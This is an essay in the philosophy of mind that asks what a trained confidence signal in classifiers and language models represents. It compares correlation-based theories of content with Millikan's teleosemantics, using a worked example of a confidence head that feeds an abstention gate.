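# What a trained confidence signal represents: teleosemantic and consumer-based accounts

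## Confidence signals and the things they might be about

A confidence signal is a number that a system produces, internally or as an output, and that tends to rise with the system's chance of being right. Image classifiers and language models produce such numbers, and *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2023) reviews evidence of similar quantities in the brains of rodents, monkeys and people. Engineers use the machine signals to decide when a system may act alone and when a person should check its work. What these signals represent is less clear. A score that rises with correct answers usually also rises when the input resembles the training examples and when the network's internal activity strongly favours one answer, so it could be about any of these three things.

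The question is an instance of an old problem in the philosophy of mind: how a physical state comes to be about one thing and not another. One family of answers, teleosemantics, ties what a representation is about to functions, or roughly, what the mechanisms that make and use it are for. Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea have each worked out a detailed version.

### How a confidence head and a gate work

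Some confidence signals are by-products of generating text. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it generates, and these probabilities tend to be higher when the answer is right. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measured this effect by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over each answer. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher average 73 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

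Other signals come from a confidence head, a small trained component that reads a network's internal activity and outputs a confidence signal. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, built a very simple one. They took a language model with two billion parameters and froze it, so that nothing in it could change. The model answered questions with known answers, and a program marked each answer correct or incorrect. (For most of the questions, "correct" meant that the answer contained the reference answer or shared enough words with it.) For each answer they recorded the 2,304 numbers in the network's last layer at the final token, where the activity can depend on the question and the answer together. The head turns those numbers into one:

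p = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the list of recorded numbers after rescaling, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that p moves towards 1 for answers marked correct and towards 0 for the others. The trained head then scores new, unmarked answers.

Heads can have other targets. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, trained a head on an image classifier to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, even when the classifier picks a different one. If that probability is above one half, the classifier's choice is guaranteed to be right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the choice is guaranteed to be wrong. Between those values, the choice may be right or wrong.

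A gate compares the confidence signal with a threshold and either lets the answer through or withholds it. Withholding is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer or taking a safe option instead. *SelectiveNet* (2019) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. The system that Alves and Vermeersch describe acts on answers above the threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Without the gate, about 81 per cent of the model's answers were correct. With the threshold at 0.5, 95 per cent of the answers that passed were correct, and 76 per cent of all the correct answers passed.

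The gate can be part of the model itself. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* used the signal to retrain the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the kinds of questions that scored low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models abstention as a comparison of confidence with an implicit threshold.

A gate works best with a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. This is different from calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A signal is calibrated if about 60 per cent of the answers scored 0.6 are correct, and likewise for every other score. A system that gave every answer the same score, equal to its overall success rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate. Alves and Vermeersch found a milder version of this when they asked the language model to state its own confidence.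 Its scores differed from the observed accuracy by only 0.07 on average, compared with 0.22 for the trained head. But they took just eight distinct values across 10,705 answers and barely separated right answers from wrong ones, while the head's scores separated them far better.

### A small worked system

Real confidence heads output a continuous range of scores, and real networks have thousands of internal quantities, so an invented example with round numbers is easier to follow. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into classes, and its confidence head has only two outputs, 0.9 ("High") and 0.4 ("Low"). The training set has 1,000 photographs, each with a record of whether the margin was large, whether the input was familiar, and whether the answer was correct. The margin is the gap between the network's score for its chosen class and its score for the runner-up. An input is familiar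 if it closely resembles other training images.

| Head's output | Cases | Margin large | Input familiar | Answer correct | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (0.9) | 700 | 690 | 665 | 630 | answers |
| Low (0.4) | 300 | 10 | 135 | 120 | abstains |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 800 | 750 | |

The head is perfectly calibrated over these cases, since 630 is 90% of 700 and 120 is 40% of 300. So none of the puzzles below comes from miscalibration.

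A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. If p is the chance of being correct, answering has an expected score of p − 4(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.8. This is one case of a general rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake so that answering is worthwhile only above a chance t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale of points, but cautions that it only supplies an incentive and cannot ensure that a model's estimate of its own chances is accurate.

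Over the training set, the gate scores 630 − (4 × 70) = 350 points. If the classifier had answered every time, it would have lost 250 points. The gate improves the score, and it can do so because of the head's output.

### Content, error and function

The content of a representation is what it represents as being so, or what it directs something to do. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries the content. Ink marks are the vehicle of a written sentence; here the vehicle is the value 0.9 or 0.4 in the head's output. Examining the vehicle will not reveal its content, just as chemical analysis of the ink would not reveal what a sentence means.

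A representation misrepresents when its content is false. Such cases are much of the reason for talking about content. According to Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, correct representation explains successful behaviour and misrepresentation explains failure, as when someone misperceives the ground and therefore stumbles. A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, and simple theories can fail to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and believes that she has seen a cat. If a belief were about whatever causes beliefs of that type, hers would be about cats or small foxes, and she would not be mistaken.

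Many theories distinguish the producer of a signal, the mechanism that makes it, from the consumer, the mechanism that uses it. A beaver that slaps its tail on the water produces a danger signal, and the beavers that dive on hearing it are the consumers. In the worked system, the head and the network that feeds it are the producer, and the gate is the consumer.

A thing's function is an effect that explains why selection, learning or a designer favoured it, and that it can fail to produce. The possibility of failure separates a function from a habit or tendency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has that function, which is why biologists can call it damaged. Teleosemantic theories use this difference between what a thing is for and what it does to explain how a representation can be false.

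Whether a signal has any content at all is also open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates this question from the question of what content the signal has, while Shea thinks a single theory should answer both.

### The candidates

The most natural reading of High is that the answer is correct. Neuroscientists often define confidence this way. In *Confidence and certainty*, Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016) propose using "confidence" for the probability that a decision is correct and "certainty" for all the other probability distributions that a brain might encode. Fleming similarly distinguishes uncertainty about the world from confidence in one's own judgement. A person can be unsure how far a line tilts, and separately unsure whether "clockwise" was the right answer. On this reading High may also be a metarepresentation, a representation whose correctness depends on the content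 of another representation, because whether the answer "cat" is correct depends on what "cat" means.

A high confidence score might instead mean that the input is familiar. Researchers often assess uncertainty scores as if they measured familiarity. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), for instance, tests whether a model's confidence drops on images unlike those it trained on. Familiarity and correctness usually go together, but a classifier can label a strange photograph correctly or mislabel a familiar sort of photograph in which two classes look alike. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that much work on detecting novel inputs confuses whether a model is unsure which label to assign with whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

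High might also be about the reliability of one of the system's own internal states. Proposals of this kind are common in the study of perception. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, suggest that the average strength of response in visual cortex encodes a feature of the stimulus, while the variability of the neurons' gain encodes how uncertain that feature is. *Metacognition* describes the feeling of knowing something as drawing on the certainty of a memory.

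The table's "margin large" label does not capture this reading, because it describes the size of the margin, an internal fact that anyone could establish by subtracting one of the network's scores from another without looking at a photograph. The reliability of the large-margin state is how often the answer is right when the network is in that state, which is a relation between the state and the world. The table implies that large margins go with correct answers in between 620 and 640 of their 700 occurrences, or about nine times in ten. Behind a fogged lens, the same network might produce large margins just as often but be right only half the time when it did, so their reliability would fall sharply without any change in the margins themselves.

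Experimenters can separate the two in people as well. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* cites a study in which people judged the average colour of an array. Their confidence depended more on how much the colours varied, which bears on how reliable the evidence is, than on how far the average lay from the boundary between the two answers. That distance is the experiment's closest equivalent to a margin.

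So there are really two inward-looking candidates, the state's reliability and the bare fact that the margin is large.

All of these contents are descriptive, in that each is a way things might be. The signal might instead have directive content, which is something to be done, with High meaning "answer" and Low meaning "hold back". A directive is neither true nor false, and it succeeds if the thing gets done. If High means "answer" and the gate releases a wrong answer, the directive has succeeded, however bad the result. A signal can also have both kinds of content at once. In Shea's account, a honeybee's dance represents where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. A confidence signal could in principle likewise combine "the answer is correct" with "answer".

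### Three ways to fix the content

One proposal is that the training target determines what the output is about. The training labels marked answers as correct or incorrect, so the output is about correctness. On this proposal, a head trained on the target that Corbière and colleagues chose would have a different content, even if a gate used it in the same way. The target also has to be stated carefully, because the labels in Alves and Vermeersch's training set strictly record whether an answer matched a reference answer.

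Another proposal is that what High represents depends on how the gate uses it and on what must be true for that use to succeed. Millikan's theory starts from what the consumer needs, and Shea's from whatever explains why the system's successful behaviour was kept.

The remaining proposal is that the signal is about whatever it correlates with most closely, which in the worked system is the margin.

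The choice matters because it determines which outputs count as errors. If High means that a condition holds and Low means that it does not, the number of errors in the same 1,000 outputs varies greatly with the condition chosen.

| Content of High | False Highs | False Lows | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is correct | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| The input is familiar | 35 | 135 | 170 |
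| The margin is large | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The table has no row for reliability because it does not record reliability case by case. If High means that the network is in a state that usually produces right answers, then High can be true even when the answer is wrong, as long as such cases are rare. Similarly, if we read 0.9 as a probability, one wrong answer does not refute it, though a long run of them would count heavily against it.

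Li and colleagues give an example that shows how the readings differ. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture contains the features that separate cats from dogs. Suppose the margin is large and the head outputs High. The head has misrepresented the situation if High means that the answer is correct or that the input is familiar, and the obvious remedy is to train a better head. But if High means only that the margin is large, the head was accurate, and the engineers made the mistake by letting a large margin open the gate.

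## What the signal correlates with

The proposal that a signal is about whatever it correlates with most closely is practical to apply. Researchers need only record the signal and its surroundings, without asking what the system is for or how it came about. Much neuroscience already works this way. Artiga and Sebastián note in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that many researchers take a cell in the early visual system to represent whichever stimulus is most likely to make it respond strongly. Philosophers call such theories informational, using "information" in the statistical sense that one event carries information about another if it changes the other's probability.

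### From certainty to comparison

Fred Dretske gave the classic account of how a state carries information in 1981. On his account, a state R carries the information that S only if the probability of S given R, P(S|R), is 1 under certain background conditions. S must also have been less than certain beforehand, since otherwise R would add no information.

In the worked system, High fails this requirement for every candidate. Even a large margin, the candidate most closely correlated with High, is missing in 10 of High's 700 occurrences. A signal that met the requirement could never misrepresent S, because it would never occur without S. Dretske tried to allow for error by separating a learning period, in which the signal is never wrong, from a later period in which it can be. Artiga and Sebastián reply that the same difficulties seem to reappear within the learning period. Confidence heads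 support their reply. If High means that the answer is correct, the worked head wrongly produced High 70 times on its own training set.

Later informational theories give up certainty and compare probabilities. The psychologist Marius Usher proposed in *A statistical referential theory of content* (2001) that a concept represents the things most likely to have caused it, whatever did cause it this time. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, condense the theory into two conditions. A signal R represents S if and only if

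1. P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every other candidate S′, and
2. P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every other signal R′ that the system has.

The first condition compares things the signal might be about, and the second compares signals. Suppose one group of neurons responds mainly to dogs and another to mammals in general. Dogs may set off the mammal neurons more reliably than any other animal does, but activity in the dog neurons is a better sign of a dog, so only the dog neurons represent dogs. These conditions make error possible, because the dog neurons still represent a dog when a fat cat sets them off.

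The order of the terms in the first condition matters. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, describes a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. The probability of danger given an alarm is low, but the probability of an alarm given danger is high, so the alarm can still represent danger.

These are the figures for High:

| Candidate | P(S given High) | Base rate P(S) | Ratio | P(High given S) |
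| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The margin is large | 0.986 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 0.986 |
| The input is familiar | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| The answer is correct | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.84 |

The ratio, the first column divided by the second, measures how much High raises the probability of each candidate condition. By Bayes' theorem it equals P(High|S)/P(High), so it ranks the candidates in the same order as Usher's first condition. His second condition does not distinguish between them, because all three are more probable given High than given Low.

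The margin ranks first on both measures, but familiarity and correctness swap places. A High output raises the probability of each by 15 percentage points. Familiarity ends up more probable because it was more common to begin with, while correctness has the larger proportional rise. Familiarity ranks above correctness again on mutual information, a standard measure of statistical dependence, which averages over both of the head's outputs and is 0.74 bits for the margin, 0.22 for familiarity and 0.19 for correctness. So "whatever it correlates with most closely" is not a definite proposal until it specifies a measure and gives a reason for choosing that measure over the others.

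### Skyrms's vector

The philosopher Brian Skyrms does not look for a single winner. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how far the signal changes probabilities. In the full account, as Birch explains in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, the informational content of a signal R is a list, or vector, with one entry for each possible state of the world:

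log₂ [P(S|R) / P(S)]

An entry is positive if the signal makes that state more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. High carries information about correctness, familiarity and margin at once. Its vector is (0.26, −1.32) for correct and wrong answers, (0.25, −2.00) for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and (0.49, −4.39) for large and small margins.

A vector can't be true or false, so Skyrms derives a proposition from it by looking at which states the signal rules out. If a signal reduces a state's probability to zero, the vector's entry for that state is −∞, and the signal's propositional content is that one of the remaining states obtains. Birch shows that such content can never be false, because a false signal would have to occur in a state it rules out, and a signal rules out a state only if it never occurs in that state. In the worked system,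 High sometimes accompanies wrong answers, unfamiliar inputs and small margins, so it rules out none of them and has no substantive propositional content about any of the three.

Skyrms later separated the two kinds of content. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) discuss female *Photuris* fireflies, predators that copy the mating flash of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. The flash correlates with the presence of a receptive female or a hungry predator, and if that is its content, it is true in both cases. To count the predator's flash as false, they take its content from the encounters in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Birch instead uses the information that a signal would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. Both proposals use more than the actual correlations to determine content.

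Skyrms also counts information about what the receiver will do. The gate answers every time the head outputs High and 70 per cent of the time overall, which gives a ratio of 1/0.7, or 1.43, slightly higher than the margin's 1.41. By this measure, High correlates best with the gate's response. Usher can exclude that result because he requires a signal's object to be among its causes. The same requirement makes it harder to treat correctness as the signal's object, since the margin plainly helps to cause High, while correctness is a relation between an answer and the thing photographed.

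### The red object

The confidence signal correlates better with the margin than with correctness, which is an example of a general problem. Signals tend to correlate better with nearby causes than with distant ones, because each step between a distant cause and the signal can go wrong. Sebastián and Artiga argue that correlation therefore cannot show whether a representation is about another representation or merely caused by it.

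In Sebastián and Artiga's example, a red object moves towards someone. One part of the visual system represents red, another represents movement, and together they produce a final state that represents a red moving object. When the system mistakes a still red object for a moving one, the movement state and the final state both occur, although there is no moving object. Sebastián and Artiga infer that the final state correlates at least as well with the movement state as with red moving objects. The final state could then meet Usher's first condition for representing the movement state. If most moving things are red, it also meets the second, because no other state is a better sign of the movement state. If most moving things are green, the same problem arises for the state that represents green moving objects.

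The argument also applies in the opposite direction, to a state that represents one's own seeing of red, such as the belief "I am seeing something red". This belief may be harder to trigger than the red state. Sebastián and Artiga suppose that it occurs only when the activation of the red state passes a reliability threshold of 0.8, whereas red objects set off the red state 60 per cent of the time and pink ones 15 per cent. They conclude that the belief is a better sign of a red object than the red state is, and so meets the second condition for representing the object.

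These figures are inconsistent. The 0.8 is supposed to be the probability of a strong activation given a red object, but strong activations are a subset of all activations, so red objects cannot produce them more often than they produce activations of any strength. The argument works better with the conditional probabilities reversed. A red object may well be more likely given a strong activation than given an activation of any strength, which would make the strong activation a better sign of red.

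For the first condition, Sebastián and Artiga add a "deviant path", in which something else in the environment that usually appears alongside red objects can also trigger the belief. The belief may then occur even when a red object fails to trigger the red state. It could therefore follow red objects more reliably than it follows the red state, and Usher's conditions would make it a representation of red objects. They find this unacceptable because a coincidence in the surroundings would deprive the creature of beliefs about its own perception.

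### Excluding the inside of the system

Chris Eliasmith, whose theory resembles Usher's, anticipated part of the problem. Eliasmith (2005) holds that a signal refers to the set of causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence under all stimulus conditions. (He distinguishes this referent from the signal's content, the properties that the signal ascribes to the referent.) He points out that the highest dependence is probably with another internal state, which would result in "a kind of solipsism". So he excludes any cause that falls under the computational description of the system. In the worked system, this would exclude the margin, which the network computes and the head reads.

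One of Sebastián and Artiga's two replies is that computations are defined over representations, so we would need to know which states are representations, and how their contents are related, before we could apply the exclusion. This reply is weak when applied to a confidence head, because an engineer can write down every multiplication and addition in the network without deciding what any of the numbers represent.

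Their other, stronger reply is that some internal states may represent other internal states. Some theories of consciousness, for instance, hold that a person consciously sees red only if one brain state represents another. Those theories may be false, but a definition of representation should not settle that. Eliasmith's rule would likewise settle in advance whether High is about the state of the network, which is one of the questions at issue.

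The exclusion also fails to achieve its purpose. Artiga and Sebastián point out that it does not rule out nearby causes outside the system, such as light reaching the eye or things that merely look like faces. Suppose the example classifier always treats the same photograph in the same way. Then some set of possible photographs produces High, and a photograph's membership in that set correlates perfectly with High. Membership is a fact about something outside the network, and High is never wrong about it.

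If we also exclude such contrived conditions, the remaining candidates are familiarity and correctness. Correctness has the slightly higher ratio, 1.20 to 1.19. The table in the previous section implies that at least 15 photographs were familiar, wrongly classified and scored Low. Removing 15 of these from the 1,000 gives familiarity the higher ratio, 1.19 to 1.18, even though the network, head and gate are unchanged.

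Artiga and Sebastián make a similar objection with insects. Droneflies are harmless but look like bees, and a predator may avoid both. If each sets off the predator's "bee" state 60 per cent of the time, and there are three droneflies for every two bees, most occurrences of the state are false alarms. If bees also evolve to look a little less typical, droneflies set off the state more reliably than bees do. The state then represents droneflies under Usher's first condition, which makes it hard to understand why the predator avoids the insect. Saying that the state represents anything that looks like a bee would again replace the bee with a nearby cause.

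### How much of the argument survives

The philosophers Rosa Cao and Dan Ryder published comments alongside Sebastián and Artiga's paper, and Ryder found a mistake in the first half of the argument. Many moving things are not red, so the movement state often occurs without the red-moving-object state. If one moving thing in five is red, the red-moving-object state follows the movement state only about a fifth of the time, but it may follow red moving objects nearly always. Usher's first condition then gives the right answer. To repair the argument, Ryder proposed comparing the object with the combination of the red state and the movement state. That combination is the immediate cause of the red-moving-object state and predicts it better than the object does. Sebastián and Artiga conceded the mistake and accepted the repair.

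The worked system does not need the repair, because Ryder's objection depends on an internal state that often leads to some other result, and 690 of the 700 large margins led to High.

Cao objected that the assumption about nearby causes often fails for vision. People recognise an object from many angles and in many kinds of light, so a single high-level state may correlate better with the object than with any one of the low-level states that lead to it. Sebastián and Artiga answered that the high-level state would correlate better still with at least one of those low-level states occurring. This answer is sound if any such set of alternatives is a legitimate candidate for what the state represents. Usher and others restrict the candidates to objects or natural kinds, but Ryder thinks these restrictions are arbitrary, since people also represent categories that aren't natural kinds, such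 as furniture. He also points out that, without a restriction, some contrived candidate always correlates better. For example, a representation of squares correlates better with squares in good light than with squares in general.

Cao's criticism of the second half is more damaging. Cao asks why a state should count as a metarepresentation if an external condition predicts it better than any internal one does. Sebastián and Artiga stipulate that it is one. Someone who relies on correlation could reply that in such surroundings the state is about red objects, and that some other state might represent the creature's own perception. Sebastián and Artiga answer that cognitive theories need to draw the distinction in the right places. That is a reason to want a better theory, but it does not show that their imagined state is a clear counterexample.

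Cao also disputes their reading of Usher. According to Cao, Usher offered the two conditions as separate schemes for two kinds of content. They accept that Cao may be right, but reply that a case that meets both conditions also meets each one individually.

The repaired first half of the argument therefore succeeds against any theory on which a signal represents its strongest correlate, but the second half is at best suggestive. The first half also does not fully support its conclusion about metarepresentation, because a signal can correlate with an internal state without being about what that state represents. The margin is only a difference between two scores, so a signal about it need not be a metarepresentation. High may be a metarepresentation if it represents correctness, but it correlates more strongly with the margin.

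Purely informational theories still have defenders. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, presents one intended to solve the problem of misrepresentation. Sebastián and Artiga consider adding functions instead, so that a signal represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. They warn that this still leaves open whether its function is to carry information about the world or about another internal state. If some fact about selection, or about the mechanism that uses the signal, can settle that, the correlation may no longer help determine what the signal represents. Cao would not mind that, though Sebastián and Artiga disagree with each other about how likely it is.

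The gate example suggests that correlation still matters to a signal's content, but that its strength does not decide that content. If High still accompanied a large margin 690 times in 700, but a correct answer only 500 times, the gate would lose 300 points instead of gaining 350. Its success depends on how often High accompanies a correct answer, even though High accompanies a large margin more often.

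## Millikan: what the consumer needs to be true

On Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for its consumer to succeed in the way it has succeeded before. Millikan published the theory in a 1984 book and gave a shorter version in *Biosemantics* (1989). Her *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) added an account of signals that describe and direct at the same time.

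### Functions and Normal conditions

For Millikan, a thing's proper function is the effect that explains why things of its type continue to be reproduced, even if that effect is uncommon. Anything that moves too close to the eye triggers a blink, and many blinks keep nothing out, but the reflex has lasted because some blinks keep out foreign matter. Keeping out foreign matter is therefore the reflex's function, and a blink that keeps nothing out fails to perform it, however typical that blink is.

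Millikan calls the conditions under which a mechanism performed its function, in the cases that explain its survival, "Normal" with a capital N. These conditions can be statistically rare, and they exclude lucky successes. For example, someone who wrongly believes that there is an umbrella in the closet may stay dry because the rain stops, but the belief has not helped in the way that explains why we have beliefs.

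An item can have a function even if nothing exactly like it has existed before. A chameleon's skin changes its pigment to match the surroundings, and each resulting pattern has the function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has displayed that pattern before. Millikan calls such functions "derived" (*In Defense of Proper Functions*). If the mechanism that makes the item is working in conditions that are not Normal, it may make something that cannot do its job, such as a false representation.

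To apply the theory to the worked system, suppose that engineers kept the head and the gate because together they improved the score on the 1,000 training photographs. (Whether training alone could give them functions is a separate question.)

### From use to content

A representation stands between a producer and a consumer that cooperate. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the producer of a descriptive sign has the function of matching the sign to some state of affairs, so that the consumer can perform a task when and only when that state obtains. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, condenses the standard version of the theory into three conditions. A signal R has the content C if and only if

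1. R stands between a producer and a consumer that cooperate by means of such signals,
2. the producer has the function of producing R when C obtains, and
3. C is the condition, specific to R, under which the consumer's response to R succeeded in the past.

Vervet monkeys illustrate how the consumer's response determines what a signal represents. They run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. *Teleosemantics* takes each call to be true in the circumstance where the response helps the monkey survive, so the calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes.

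*Biosemantics* also discusses bacteria that oxygen can kill. They contain tiny magnets that steer them along the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points downwards as well as north, so following it takes the bacteria away from the oxygen-rich surface. Although the magnets respond only to magnetism, the bacteria survive by reaching water with little oxygen, so Millikan takes the magnets to represent the direction of that water. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* give the general principle that a representation's role in the device it serves fixes its content. If someone holds a bar magnet over the dish and the bacteria swim up towards the oxygen, their magnets have misrepresented the direction of the low-oxygen water, even though they lined up with the field around them.

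This answers the idea that a signal represents its strongest correlate. The magnets correlate best with the local magnetic field, just as High correlates best with a large margin. Mann and Pain likewise distinguish natural covariation from a mapping that the producer and consumer have the function of maintaining. Only such a mapping gives a standard by which a signal can be wrong.

### What the gate needs

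Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain why such a mapping should count as representation. A consumer could simply do the same thing every time. If it does better by letting a signal guide it, they argue, a full explanation of the improvement must mention a relation between the signal and the world. For the gate, the comparison looks like this:

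| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer every time | 750 | 250 | −250 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 700 at random (average) | 525 | 175 | −175 |
| Answer only on High | 630 | 70 | +350 |

The gate withholds 300 answers, 120 of them right and 180 wrong. Releasing them would have scored 120 − (4 × 180) = −600 points, so withholding them raises the total from −250 to +350. Answering less often explains only part of this gain. A gate that released 700 answers at random would score −175 on average, so selecting which 700 to release adds the other 525 points.

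The gain depends on whether the released answers are correct. If ten of the right answers that the gate released had been wrong, the score would have fallen by 50 points, regardless of the margins or how familiar the photographs were. If ten of the unfamiliar photographs that scored High had been familiar, with the same answers, the score would have stayed at 350. The gate also lost points in many cases where the other candidate conditions held. At least 60 of the 70 wrong answers it released had a large margin, and at least 35 were for familiar photographs.

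Familiarity and the margin belong to an earlier stage of the explanation, where they help explain how the head produces High in the right cases. The gate benefits from them only insofar as they accompany correct answers.

The gate also needs electricity, but that isn't part of what High means. Artiga's phrase "specific to R" excludes such background conditions, since the gate needs electricity after both High and Low. Correctness is not a background condition, because releasing an answer succeeds if the answer is right, while withholding it succeeds if the answer is wrong.

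So High means that the answer is correct and Low that it is wrong. On this reading Low is false in 120 of its 300 occurrences, but Millikan's account allows a signal to be false far more often than that. A beaver that dives for no reason loses a little time, and one that ignores a real danger may die, so beavers do well to heed a danger signal even if it is usually false. Given the gate's payoffs, withholding is better than answering whenever more than one answer in five is wrong, so Low could be false almost 80 per cent of the time and the gate would still do well to act on it.

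### One threshold and a graded scale

A real head may output many of its numbers only once. Honeybee dances raise the same problem. The angle of a bee's dance to the vertical corresponds to the angle between the food and the sun, and the number of waggles corresponds to the distance. Artiga explains that selection favoured the rule that maps dances to locations, so a dance that no bee has performed before still has a content. An output of 0.8731 could get its content in the same way, provided the gate needs the outputs to follow some rule.

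A gate with one threshold needs only a crude rule. If 0.81 and 0.99 are both above the threshold, the gate treats them alike, so its performance does not depend on whether answers scored 0.99 are right more often than those scored 0.81. Shuffling the scores above the threshold would not change any of its decisions. The confidence score therefore has no graded content for this gate, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

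The signal could still have the coarser content "the chance of being right is above 0.8". This reading fits the arithmetic, because releasing a group of answers raises the score only if more than 80 per cent of them are right. That figure comes from the payoffs, not from the gate's threshold, since any threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 would release the same answers in the worked system.

Millikan's treatment of the blink nevertheless favours the simpler content, "the answer is correct". Natural selection also works on averages, and the reflex has lasted because enough blinks are useful. Yet its function is to keep things out of the eye, not merely to act when the chance of something getting in is high enough. Similarly, the gate earned points only from correct answers, and an answer with a 0.9 chance of being right still loses 4 points if it is wrong. The 0.8 is the proportion of correct answers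 that makes the arrangement worth keeping.

The reply assumes that the gate's function applies to each answer separately. If the engineers cared only about the monthly total, a single wrong answer might not be a failure, and the reading in terms of chances would be more attractive. On Millikan's theory, the content depends on the function, and the history of a real gate may not settle which of these functions it has.

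A different consumer would need the whole confidence scale. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer varies from job to job, and the gate receives it along with the confidence signal. For penalties of 1, 4 and 9 points, the gate should release answers whose chance of being right is above 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Given a signal of 0.85, it releases the answer at the two lower penalties and abstains at the highest. Those decisions are the best choices at all three penalties only if answers with that score are right between 80 and 90 per cent of the time. Each additional penalty narrows the range, so a gate that faces enough of them needs a well-calibrated signal. "The answer is correct" is then too coarse to be the signal's content, because it cannot explain why 0.85 and 0.95 should lead to different decisions.

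### Describing and directing

Millikan argues that some representations are descriptive and directive at once, and names them pushmi-pullyu representations after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Her first example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it has the directive content "come here now and eat". It can feed them only if there is food, so it also has the descriptive content "here's food now". The call leads directly to the action, without the chicks forming a belief about the food, combining it with a desire to eat and working out what to do. Millikan considers such signals more primitive than beliefs and desires, because a pure description or a pure directive is useful only to a creature that can combine the two.

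High fits this pattern. Its function is to make the gate release the answer, and the release succeeds only if the answer is correct. High therefore directs the gate to answer and describes the answer as correct. When the gate releases one of the 70 wrong answers, it carries out the directive, but the description is false. The gate has no separate representation of its goal to combine with the signal.

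The gate with varying penalties, by contrast, combines two numbers before it acts, so an output of 0.85 no longer prompts any particular action. The change that gives the number graded content therefore also makes it more purely descriptive. Pain and Mann associate purely descriptive signals, which correspond to a state of the world without prompting any single action, with complex systems like this one.

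Ward (2026) sets a stricter test for directive content. On this account, directive representations help explain how a system achieves an outcome in varying conditions, so a directive state must be able to contribute to the outcome without depending on any particular behaviour. High seems to fail this test because it only opens the gate. A system that could pursue a correct answer by replying, looking the answer up or asking a person would be a better candidate. If Ward is right, High may still be descriptive, but "answer" is not part of its content.

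### A second consumer

Suppose the engineers now add a labeller, which sends every photograph scored Low to people who label it for further training. Labelling costs money, and in this example it improves the classifier only if the photograph is unlike those already in the training set. The labeller therefore succeeds when the photograph is unfamiliar. Of the 300 photographs scored Low, 180 have wrong answers and 165 are unfamiliar. The original figures don't specify how many are both, so suppose 120 are.

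| Photographs scored Low | Number | Withholding the answer | Sending for labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer, unfamiliar input | 120 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Wrong answer, familiar input | 60 | succeeds | fails |
| Correct answer, unfamiliar input | 45 | fails | succeeds |
| Correct answer, familiar input | 75 | fails | fails |

No combination of the two conditions works well as a content shared by the gate and the labeller. "The answer is wrong and the input is unfamiliar" is false in 60 cases where the gate was right to withhold the answer. "The answer is wrong or the input is unfamiliar" is true in 225 cases, but the gate failed in 45 of those and the labeller failed in 60.

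The signal has two separate contents, which account for both records. Millikan holds that a representation has its content relative to a function, and infers that the same representation can have two contents at once. She had descriptive and directive contents in mind, but the reasoning extends to two consumers. For the gate, Low means the answer is wrong, and for the labeller it means the input is unfamiliar. When the classifier correctly labels an unfamiliar photograph and the head outputs Low, the signal is false for the gate and true for the labeller.

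These are two different contents, not two descriptions of one. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, distinguishes a thing that has several functions from a thing whose one function fits several descriptions. If Low had one function under two descriptions, the gate and the labeller would always succeed or fail together, but in 105 of the 300 cases one succeeds and the other fails.

Low therefore lacks determinate content only if a signal must have exactly one content for all its consumers. If we drop that requirement, an engineer who wants to know how many Lows were false has to specify the consumer, because 120 were false for the gate and 135 for the labeller.

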